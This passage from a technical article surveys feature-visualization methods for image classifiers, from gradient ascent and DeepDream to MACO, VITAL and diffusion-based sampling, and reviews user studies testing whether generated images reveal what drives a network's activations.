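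Real scores aren't weighted sums of objects, and the loop can stop at an image that scores higher only than very similar ones. Still, the method can reveal cues that have no location, which LIME, for example, can't. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a network trained on images with their colour channels in the wrong order. The images generated for its classes had the same wrong colours, while accuracy figures and heatmaps might well not have revealed the problem.

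### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score because the probability also depends on rival scores. When they tried the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had the same experience but suggest another possible reason, which is that the probability may simply be harder to maximise. The gradients make this plausible:

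$$\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x} = P_k\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} - \sum_i P_i \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \log P_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} - \sum_i P_i \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}.$$

If a network with 1,000 classes gives each a probability of about 0.001 at the start, the factor $P_k$ makes the first steps about a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm removes that factor.

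Nguyen and colleagues report that maximising the log-probability of a class works well, whereas Olah and colleagues found an equivalent method no better than maximising the raw probability. The constraints on the image may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used a second network to produce realistic images, and Olah and colleagues agree that maximising the probability works well when the constraints are that strong. *DEXTER* (2025), which produces its images with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, maximises the log-probability for classes and the plain activation for neurons inside the classifier.

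Maximising the score also has a weakness, because the objective doesn't include the scores of other classes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an antelope. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" score will probably also score highly for "impala", possibly even higher than for "hartebeest".

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of every score but leaves all the probabilities the same, because softmax cancels it. Suppose an arm adds 1 to the score of all 1,000 classes. The class image for "dumbbell" still includes the arm, with a value of 1 compared with 2 for the dumbbell, even though the arm has no effect on any prediction. In the gradient of the log-probability, the arm contributes $1 - \sum_i P_i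 = 0$.

This proves what is possible, but ordinary networks may be far from it. An easy check is to generate images for several unrelated classes with the same settings. If arms also appear in the "banana" image, their presence in the "dumbbell" image isn't evidence that the network associates arms with dumbbells in particular.

The class score and the log-probability also treat shared cues differently. Jets of water raise the scores of both "fireboat" and "fountain". The fireboat score includes the full effect of the jets, so an image that maximises it will show them prominently. The log-probability subtracts some of that effect when "fountain" also has a substantial probability. The score is therefore better for finding possible shortcuts, and the log-probability is better for finding what separates a class from other likely classes.

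### What the dumbbell pictures support

A class image can't show whether the network would label an arm alone as a dumbbell, because the objective leaves out the rival classes' scores. An arm alone may even add nothing to the dumbbell score. Suppose the score is $2d + 0.5\,d\,a$, so that the arm counts only when there is a dumbbell. With the same $\lambda$, the best image has $d = 2.67$ and $a = 1.33$. This is the earlier picture with a third more contrast, but an arm without a dumbbell now scores zero.

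The 2015 pictures are therefore fairly good evidence for the narrow claim that an arm raised this network's response to "dumbbell" in images that already contained dumbbells. All four pictures include arms, which must have come from the network because a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels can't produce them. But the post doesn't specify whether the target was a score or a probability, so the arms might have raised other classes' scores too. Four similar pictures also don't show that the network needs an arm. Nguyen and colleagues note that different random starts often lead to similar images even when a neuron responds to several quite different things, so a dumbbell on the floor might have scored nearly as well.

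A generated image is much stronger evidence of what a network relies on when the object it was meant to show is missing. Nguyen and colleagues generated images to make a photo-captioning network produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. For those images, at least, the branch was enough to produce the caption. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

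### Why the plain method produces noise

With no constraint on the image, optimisation usually produces something that looks like coloured static. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that directly maximising a class's probability soon produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with more than 99.99% confidence.

Starting the same loop from a photograph can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. In one well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered school bus "ostrich". Many tiny changes to the colour values can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the 120,000 colour values of a photograph 200 pixels square run from 0 to 1, and the gradient has an average size of 0.01 for each value. If a program shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, and the gradient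 stays about the same, the score rises by about 12.

The penalty on squared size limits how strong the noise can get, but it doesn't favour shapes over static. An image's squared size doesn't depend on how its pixels are arranged, so a smooth picture and a scrambled copy of it get the same penalty.

Olah and colleagues suspect that the noise comes from the layers that shrink the image, though they don't claim to fully understand why it forms. These are pooling layers and convolutional layers with a stride, where the filter moves two or more pixels at a time. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how a stride can put a pattern into the gradient. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, its positions overlap, and the pixels along a row alternate between feeding one position and feeding two. In two dimensions, some pixels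 feed four positions while their diagonal neighbours feed one. Some pixels can therefore get several times the gradient of others for reasons unrelated to the image.

Uneven filter weights have a similar effect even when the filter's positions don't overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) moves a filter of 2 by 2 pixels, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, across a uniform image two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each block of four and 1 at the other three.

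Max pooling sends the whole gradient back to the position of the largest activation in each neighbourhood, whereas average pooling shares it equally among all positions. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contains at each layer of a ResNet-50, and found that it rose sharply at the max-pooling layers. The same rises appeared in an untrained network, and replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly reduced them. In VGG16, moving the pooling window one pixel at a time instead of two also helped. This is good evidence about gradients, but the experiments didn't include class images.

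The layers can't be the whole explanation, however, and what the network has learned must matter too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, point out that the same optimisation gives grainy images on a standard network and images that closely resemble the class on an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training changes a network's weights, not its types of layer. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, still got noise from plain pixel optimisation on CLIP models, which match images with text. These were vision transformers, which have no max pooling, though cutting an image into patches works like a large stride. Ordinary training uses only photographs, so it does little to discourage a strong response to static that never occurs in them.

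*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies rapid fluctuations in the score that occur as a pixel's value changes. If the score contains a term $\sin(\omega x)$, where $x$ is the pixel's value, the term's derivative is $\omega \cos(\omega x)$, so faster fluctuations get more weight. This helps to explain why gradients differ so much between two nearly identical photographs. It doesn't explain checkerboards, because they are patterns across the image.

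Researchers often call the noise an artefact, but the gradient is correct, and following it does raise the score. Someone looking for shortcuts can't tell whether the noise contains a fine pattern that the network also uses in photographs, or only patterns that no photograph would have. The problem persists in newer networks, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation still often produces such patterns.

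### DeepDream

DeepDream, the program behind the psychedelic pictures that spread online in 2015, runs the same loop with a different target. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, Alexander Mordvintsev wrote the first version one night in May 2015, while working on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich. Google released the code that July. In *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explain that the user supplies an image and chooses which layers to enhance and how many iterations to run.

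The target is the overall size of one layer's activations. In the code, which Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* reproduces, the gradient that drives each step is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_j a_j(x)^2 = \sum_j a_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the chosen layer. Each neuron's gradient is multiplied by its current activation, so a neuron at 3 has three times the weight of a neuron at 1, and one at 0 has none. The program thus amplifies whatever the layer already detects. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it look more like one, which raises the activation of the bird neurons and gives them more weight in the next step. Early layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornaments, and later ones whole animals or buildings.

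One of the first images Mordvintsev used was a photograph of a cat. In the resulting image, the cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body. Miller attributes this to the training images, which covered 118 breeds of dog and only a few kinds of cat.

The picture does not show whether the network uses dog features to recognise cats. The formula includes no class, and the gradient starts from a layer inside the network, so the weights between that layer and the class scores have no effect on the picture. It would look the same whether a dog-face neuron raised the score for "tabby cat", lowered it or left it unchanged. The picture also depends on the starting photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

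DeepDream shows some of the patterns that a layer can detect, so it can still suggest cues that nobody had thought of. To connect one of these patterns to a class, a researcher has to go back to the class score or look at single neurons. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes looking at single neurons as the next step in the same line of research, showing what each one does and not just what is "interesting to the network".

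## Making generated images readable, and what each remedy adds

Plain optimisation usually produces static, so almost every readable class image depends on an added constraint, and each constraint affects what the picture can show. *Feature Visualization* orders the options by strength, from no constraint, which produces adversarial examples, to replacing optimisation with a search through real photographs for those that activate the neuron most. Three families lie in between: penalties on fine detail, a requirement that the image still activates the neuron after small shifts and rotations, and image generators that have learned from photographs what images look like.

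Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strongly to constrain generated images. Weakly constrained images have less to do with the images a network receives in real use, while strongly constrained ones are more realistic but may contain misleading correlations. For example, a constraint learned from photographs can itself add an arm to an image of a dumbbell, so the image may not show whether the network uses arms to recognise dumbbells.

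### Penalising fine detail

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. They were reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, but a program can subtract the same penalty from a class score. For a grey image it is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{ij})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{ij})^2\Big)^{\beta/2},$$

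and for a colour image the penalties for the three colours add up.

A row of 100 pixels whose left half is 0 and right half is 1 has one jump and a penalty of 1. If the pixels alternate between 0 and 1, the row has 99 jumps and a penalty of 99. The penalty on squared size is the same for both rows.

The exponent $\beta$ controls how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with the penalty for a gradual change. With $\beta = 1$, going from 0 to 1 adds the same penalty in one jump as in four steps of 0.25. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left isolated spikes in their images. With $\beta = 2$, the jump still adds 1 but the four steps add only 0.25, so the penalty favours gradual changes. The spikes disappear, but the edges look washed out. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also tried $\beta = 1.5$, which removed the spikes but gave a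 blurrier image than $\beta = 1$.

Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an area without smoothing across its edges, does slightly less damage.

None of these methods can draw an arm, but they can remove a cue the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognised bird feeders by a fine wire mesh, a strong penalty could remove the mesh from the generated image.

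### Shifting, scaling and rotating

The second family changes the image slightly at random before each step, so that the program looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f_k(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a small random shift, rotation or change of size. An arm that moves a few pixels is still an arm. A checkerboard that comes from a layer's stride is tied to the layer's grid, so after a random shift it falls on different pixels, and over many steps it partly cancels out. Even small changes help a lot, according to Olah and colleagues, especially in combination with a penalty on high frequencies. This method can't supply objects either, but it works against any cue that depends on an exact position or size.

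### Optimising waves instead of pixels

It is possible to write any image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large areas of light and dark to narrow ones that carry fine detail. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains. Olah and colleagues optimise these amounts instead of the pixels, after scaling them so that every frequency has equal energy. If $z$ holds the scaled amounts and $w$ the scale factors, which are smaller for finer waves, the image is

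$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels.

The scaling makes the fine waves change more slowly. In plain gradient ascent, the factor $w$ applies once when the program computes the gradient for $z$ and again when it turns $z$ back into an image. A wave with a factor of 0.1 therefore changes 100 times more slowly than one with a factor of 1. With Adam, an optimiser that evens out step sizes, the difference is closer to tenfold.

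Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The program measures these correlations in the training photographs and works with three uncorrelated mixtures of the colours instead.

*Feature Visualization* gives the full recipe for its images, which show parts of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The program takes 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it does the following to the image, in this order:

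1. It adds 16 pixels of padding, to prevent artefacts at the edges.
2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. It scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. It rotates it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. It shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the padding.

Changing to waves alters the route the program takes, but not which image has the highest score. A fine pattern can still form if the gradient pushes towards it for long enough. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method only saves time or also leads to different images. Their images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the program had not finished. But the change to waves still seemed to reduce the noise when all other constraints were turned off. Either way, the picture depends on when the program stops, and 2,560 steps may be too few to bring out a fine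 pattern that the network uses.

### Several pictures of the same neuron

A readable picture can still mislead, because it shows only one of the things that a neuron responds to. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* deals with this by generating several images together and rewarding differences between them. For each image, the program measures how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places:

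$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} A^i_{uv}\,A^j_{uv}.$$

If $g_a$ is this table of numbers for image $a$, written out as one long list, the diversity term is

$$D = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|},$$

which is higher when the lists are less alike. Because $G$ adds up over all positions, moving an object to another part of the picture hardly counts as a difference.

One neuron in GoogLeNet looked like a detector for the tops of dog heads. The picture generated for it without the diversity term had two eyes and edges that curved downwards. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to fur, and one that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

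The network may not need the arm in the dumbbell pictures, just as it may not need the dog's eyes. A varied set would show this if it included a dumbbell with no arm and nearly the same class score. An arm that appeared in only one picture would be harder to interpret, since Olah and colleagues warn that the pressure to be different can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes. Comparing the pictures' class scores would help, because an arm added only for variety needn't raise the score.

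### Learned generators

The most realistic pictures come from the third family. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched only among images that a second network, a generator, can draw. The generator takes a list of numbers called a code and turns it into an image. It had learned from ImageNet photographs to rebuild an image from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a classifier in common use at the time. If $G(y)$ is the image for code $y$ and $h$ is the activation of the neuron under study, the program looks for

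$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|.$$

Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images.

They claim that generated images have an advantage over photographs for finding shortcuts. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, it is unclear whether the grass matters. If an image generated for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, they write, "we can be more confident" that it does. But the generator also learned from photographs of lawn mowers on grass, so the grass could have come from those photographs.

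The earlier example with a dumbbell of strength $d$ and an arm of strength $a$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the class score is $2d$, so the arm doesn't affect it. With a penalty of $0.5\,(d^2 + a^2)$, pixel optimisation gives a dumbbell of strength 2 and no arm. Now suppose the program uses a generator trained only on images of held dumbbells, which can only draw the two together at equal strength, so $a = d$. The objective becomes $2d - d^2$, and the best image has a dumbbell and an arm, each of strength 1. The arm would still appear even if it lowered the score slightly. With a class score of $2d - 0.5a$, both would have a strength of 0.75.

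Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their pictures reflect the classifier or the generator. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't make everything look like an ordinary photograph. But none of the alterations separated an object from its usual surroundings, so the test provides little evidence about the grass.

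More relevant evidence comes from a video they made of one classifier's pictures during training. Early on, the images for "swimming trunks" seemed to show people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 training steps, the images had gradually changed to show the garment itself. The generator stayed the same, so the classifier must have caused the change. The generator can evidently draw trunks without the sea, but before using a generator to study dumbbells, a researcher would need to check that it can draw a dumbbell without an arm.

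Weak constraints have the opposite problem, because the network may produce an arm that nobody can recognise. It makes sense to use both kinds of constraint. A generator can suggest a cue, and a researcher can then look for it in a rougher picture made without the generator.

### Clear pictures from robust networks

Changing the network can also make pictures readable. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used adversarial training, which sets the weights $\theta$ by

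$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the small change to photograph $x$ that raises the loss $L$ most, and $y$ is the photograph's label.

They trained a ResNet-50 this way and maximised the activation of single neurons in its next-to-last layer, with no penalty, no random shifts and no generator. The pictures showed recognisable features such as stripes or red limbs. Each neuron produced the same feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that feature. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result often looked much like the starting image.

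Engstrom and colleagues argue that regularisers make it hard to separate the effects of the network and the constraint, and that their own pictures depend only on the network. This is true of the robust network, but adversarial training builds the constraint into its weights. Someone studying an ordinary classifier therefore gets pictures from a different network.

The two may also use different shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied simple linear models with separate core and spurious features. When they limited the size of $\delta$ by ordinary distance, as Engstrom and colleagues did, adversarial training made the models rely more on the spurious features.

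An example with two inputs shows one way this can happen. Suppose a dumbbell and an arm always appear together in training, at equal strength. A score that gives the dumbbell a weight of 1 and the arm a weight of 0 then equals one that gives each a weight of 0.5. A change to the input of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the first score by $\varepsilon$ but the second by only about $0.71\varepsilon$, so adversarial training favours the second, which uses the arm. Deep networks may not behave like this linear model. Even so, an arm in a robust network's picture is only a reason to test whether the ordinary network uses the same cue.

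### MACO: fixed magnitudes, optimised phases

The Fourier recipe works much less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it on a vision transformer to generate images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, these images had far more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do, a problem that images from older networks such as VGG did not have. The researchers suggest that in very deep networks the advantage the recipe gives to broad waves is no longer enough, and fine noise eventually appears however many random shifts and rotations the program applies.

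Their method, MACO, rules out the excess by fixing how strong each wave is. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of real photographs, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

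People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the program can still draw shapes. The only random alterations it needs are added noise and a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average, and it takes 256 steps.

To measure the improvement, Fel and colleagues gave images made for one network to six others. When the images were made for a ResNet, the six classifiers labelled 82% to 97% of them correctly, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the Fourier recipe. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%, respectively.

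An average of magnitudes contains no objects, so MACO can't supply an arm. But it forces every image to have the same amount of contrast as the others at each scale. A dumbbell in front of a plain wall has too little fine detail to meet this requirement, so the program has to add some to the background. MACO hides part of this filler with a transparency map, which averages the gradients over all the steps and fades out the areas where they were small.

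Fixing the magnitudes can also exclude a real cue. A mesh or a repeated watermark, unlike the average photograph, has unusually strong waves at one spacing. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image of a spurious feature may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images, and that it might then score lower on their own measures.

### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximising the class score. Their program picks 50 training photographs of the class at random and runs them through the network. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then changes a random image until the image's own sorted activations match. If $a_{(p)}$ is the $p$-th smallest of a channel's $P$ activations for the generated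 image and $\bar a_{(p)}$ is the average from the photographs, the loss for that channel is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(a_{(p)}(x) - \bar a_{(p)}\big)^2.$$

If the sorted activations for the photographs are 0, 0, 1 and 3, an image with activations of 3, 0, 1 and 0 matches exactly, because the order doesn't matter. An image with a 3 in all four places doesn't match, so VITAL avoids the repeated patterns that fill many other class images. Ignoring position may also be why VITAL has trouble with complex arrangements, such as that of an ambulance.

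Görgün and colleagues measured how recognisable the pictures are by using CLIP to classify them into ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage that CLIP classified correctly. The last column is for real photographs that the network in question had classified correctly. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the class score while matching simpler statistics of the activations. The comparison has no DeepInversion results for three of the networks.

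| Network | Fourier recipe | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

ResNet-50 gave the right label to 99.9% of the images VITAL made for it, but only 29.4% of those MACO made for it. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, whose MACO images mostly got the right label even from networks they were not made for. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, and Görgün and colleagues found that MACO's figure fell to 2.1% for larger images. VITAL's lead is probably real, but its size depends on how the researchers ran the competing methods.

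They also ran a study in which 58 people rated how well class images fitted a given word, rated images for inner neurons against the photographs that activate those neurons most, and described class images in their own words. VITAL came first in all three tasks. In the third, a language model scored how close each description was to the true class name. For VITAL images, 95% of the descriptions scored above about 0.5, while the equivalent threshold for the other methods was about 0.25.

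In a second study, 42 people predicted which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a neuron more. For class neurons, participants answered correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier recipe. These percentages are consistent with one answer per person for each method, in which case VITAL would have had three more correct answers than MACO.

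#### Whether the reference photographs bring in the arm

Pictures scored higher with both CLIP and the people in the first study when they looked like the class. A perfect picture of a dumbbell would get the top score even if the network relied entirely on arms to recognise the class, so these scores can't show how well VITAL reveals shortcuts.

A more serious problem is that the loss for class images doesn't include the class score. In ResNet-50 the matching stops at the last convolutional block, so, as with DeepDream, the weights that connect this block to the class have no effect on the picture. If most of the 50 photographs show an arm and the network has channels that respond to arms, the picture will tend to contain one, however those channels affect the dumbbell score. If a researcher picked 50 photographs without arms, the picture would probably have no arm, even if the network relied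 heavily on arms.

In one of Görgün's experiments, the researchers added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set for ResNet-50. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still labelled nearly all of them correctly. Even a random mixture of extra photographs changed the pictures, so an arm that appears in most of the reference photographs should have a stronger effect.

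VITAL can filter out features irrelevant to a neuron, but by default it does this only for neurons inside the network. Görgün and colleagues noticed that grass can activate channels in many photographs of birds even when the neuron under study responds to the beak. They therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to that neuron, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, before matching. When they tried this on the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture kept only the cap and the colour of its spores, while the usual version also had a stem. They describe the choice between the two versions as a trade-off between a picture that people find easy to understand and one that is faithful to how the network decides.

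The faithful version is the one to use for finding shortcuts. However, the watermark test by Clark and colleagues showed that relevance maps have a weakness of their own.

### Pictures from transformers

In a transformer, the same position in every token's list of numbers plays a role similar to that of a channel in a convolutional network. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) added up the values at one position over all tokens and maximised the total. They also used the Fourier method to generate class images for a transformer and three convolutional networks. The transformer's ladybird, butterfly and pineapple were recognisable but more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries.

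Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. The method could equally be responsible, since Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier recipe lets through too much fine noise on transformers. MACO also maximises the class score, yet other classifiers recognised its transformer images much more often. A diffuse picture is therefore weak evidence that a transformer does not clearly represent an object's shape. VITAL did not solve the problem for every class either, since its pictures of a scorpion and a water snake for ViT-L/32 were unclear.

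### Methods from 2026

The image with the highest activation may be nothing like a typical example. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, generated images for a model that predicts brain activity. Their images raised the predicted response of a face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore draw samples instead of looking for a maximum. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image over many small steps, and adds a push towards higher activation at each step. It aims to produce image $x$ with a probability proportional to

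$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the generator is to draw $x$ unaided, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. DEXTER and similar methods search for a text prompt instead, so they can only find what a prompt can describe.

The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 learned features (patterns of activation across many neurons) of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a common theme. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a prompt-based method. All three methods produced similar activations. EnergyDPS is slower than plain optimisation and needs more memory.

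The formula shows how a generator affects the evidence about a shortcut. Among pictures of dumbbells that are otherwise alike, the odds of an arm are the generator's own odds multiplied by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much an arm adds to the activation. If the generator draws nine dumbbells with arms for every one without, and the network ignores arms, 90% of the pictures will have an arm. If the generator draws equal numbers, but an arm adds 1 to the activation and $\beta$ is 2, the share is 88%. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would also have to count arms in dumbbell pictures that the generator draws without the push towards higher activation. Zhou and colleagues also mention the opposite risk, that a preference for natural images may leave out unnatural patterns that the network uses.

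Older methods are still in use. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) generates class images by maximising class scores for transformers trained on tissue samples. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises in Fourier space and adds a penalty that favours dark backgrounds. The penalty makes the images easier to read, but it also discourages any background cue from appearing in them.

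*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses comparisons instead of a single picture. It puts photographs that activate a feature strongly or weakly next to reconstructions with the feature turned down or up. An AI model describes the property that explains both the photographs and the changes, and a further test checks whether that description alone is enough to predict which of two new images activates the feature more. Anything the reconstruction step always adds should appear in both reconstructions, so the comparison removes it. But if that step can draw dumbbells only with arms, turning up a dumbbell feature will still add an arm.

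## How well generated images predict what a network does

Looking up the photographs that activate a neuron most is easier than generating an image, and it needs no regulariser. The main reason to generate one anyway, as Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization* (2017), is that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If most photographs of dumbbells show an arm, the ones that activate a dumbbell neuron most will show arms too, whether or not the neuron responds to arms. Optimisation that starts from noise should add an arm only if the arm raises the activation.

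Olah and colleagues still found photographs useful, because a large collection covers the whole range of activations from weak to strong, while optimisation produces only extremes. But if their argument about causes is right, people who have seen images generated for a neuron should be measurably better at predicting its response to a new photograph than people who have seen only other photographs.

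### Predicting the response to a new photograph

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well generated images help people predict what activates a channel in GoogLeNet. They generated the images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. On each trial, participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a particular channel strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the strongly activating one. As a guide, they also saw nine images with very high activations for that channel and nine with very low ones. These eighteen images were all generated in some trials and all photographs in others.

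The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they reached 92%, answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. Without either kind of image they were close to chance. The generated images therefore helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with generated images and 91% with photographs.

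People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers chose channels at random or mostly took ones that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially easy to interpret.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how networks respond to photographs, and that generated images were supposed to be more precise because they are free from the limits of natural images. This is a good answer to the question of which images are more useful, but it doesn't settle which better show what causes a response, because participants can choose correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a channel responds to dumbbells and ignores arms, but all nine strongly activating photographs show both. A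 participant who concludes that the channel responds to arms will still tend to pick the right photograph, since it probably shows an arm too.

### Predicting the effect of covering something

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that comes closer to testing whether people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square patch 90 pixels wide. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dumbbells and not to arms should choose the copy where the dumbbell is still visible.

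The researchers analysed the answers of 250 people in five groups of 50. One group saw nine generated images for each channel, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs that were blurred except for the most important patch, and the fifth saw no examples.

The group without examples was right 60% of the time. Generated images raised this to 67%, and the other three kinds of help gave 66% to 67%. Only the group without examples differed significantly from the others. Careless participants probably don't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

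Part of the 60% probably comes from guessing that the main object matters. The simple rule of choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time. Of the 180 trials, 58 were judged to have no clear main object and were counted as coin tosses, so the rule must have been right in about 69% of the rest. In the other roughly 31%, hiding more of the object did less harm than hiding something else. A picture of the true cause ought to help most in those trials, which are also most like a search for shortcuts, so separate scores for them would be more informative than the overall average.

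This experiment is the most direct evidence against the 2017 claim. People learned something from the generated images, but there is no sign that they learned more about causes than they did from photographs. The test's main weakness is the patch. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover what matters. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, it would hide about a sixth of the picture. The task therefore might not detect any very precise knowledge that people gained from generated images.

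### Whether newer networks are easier to read

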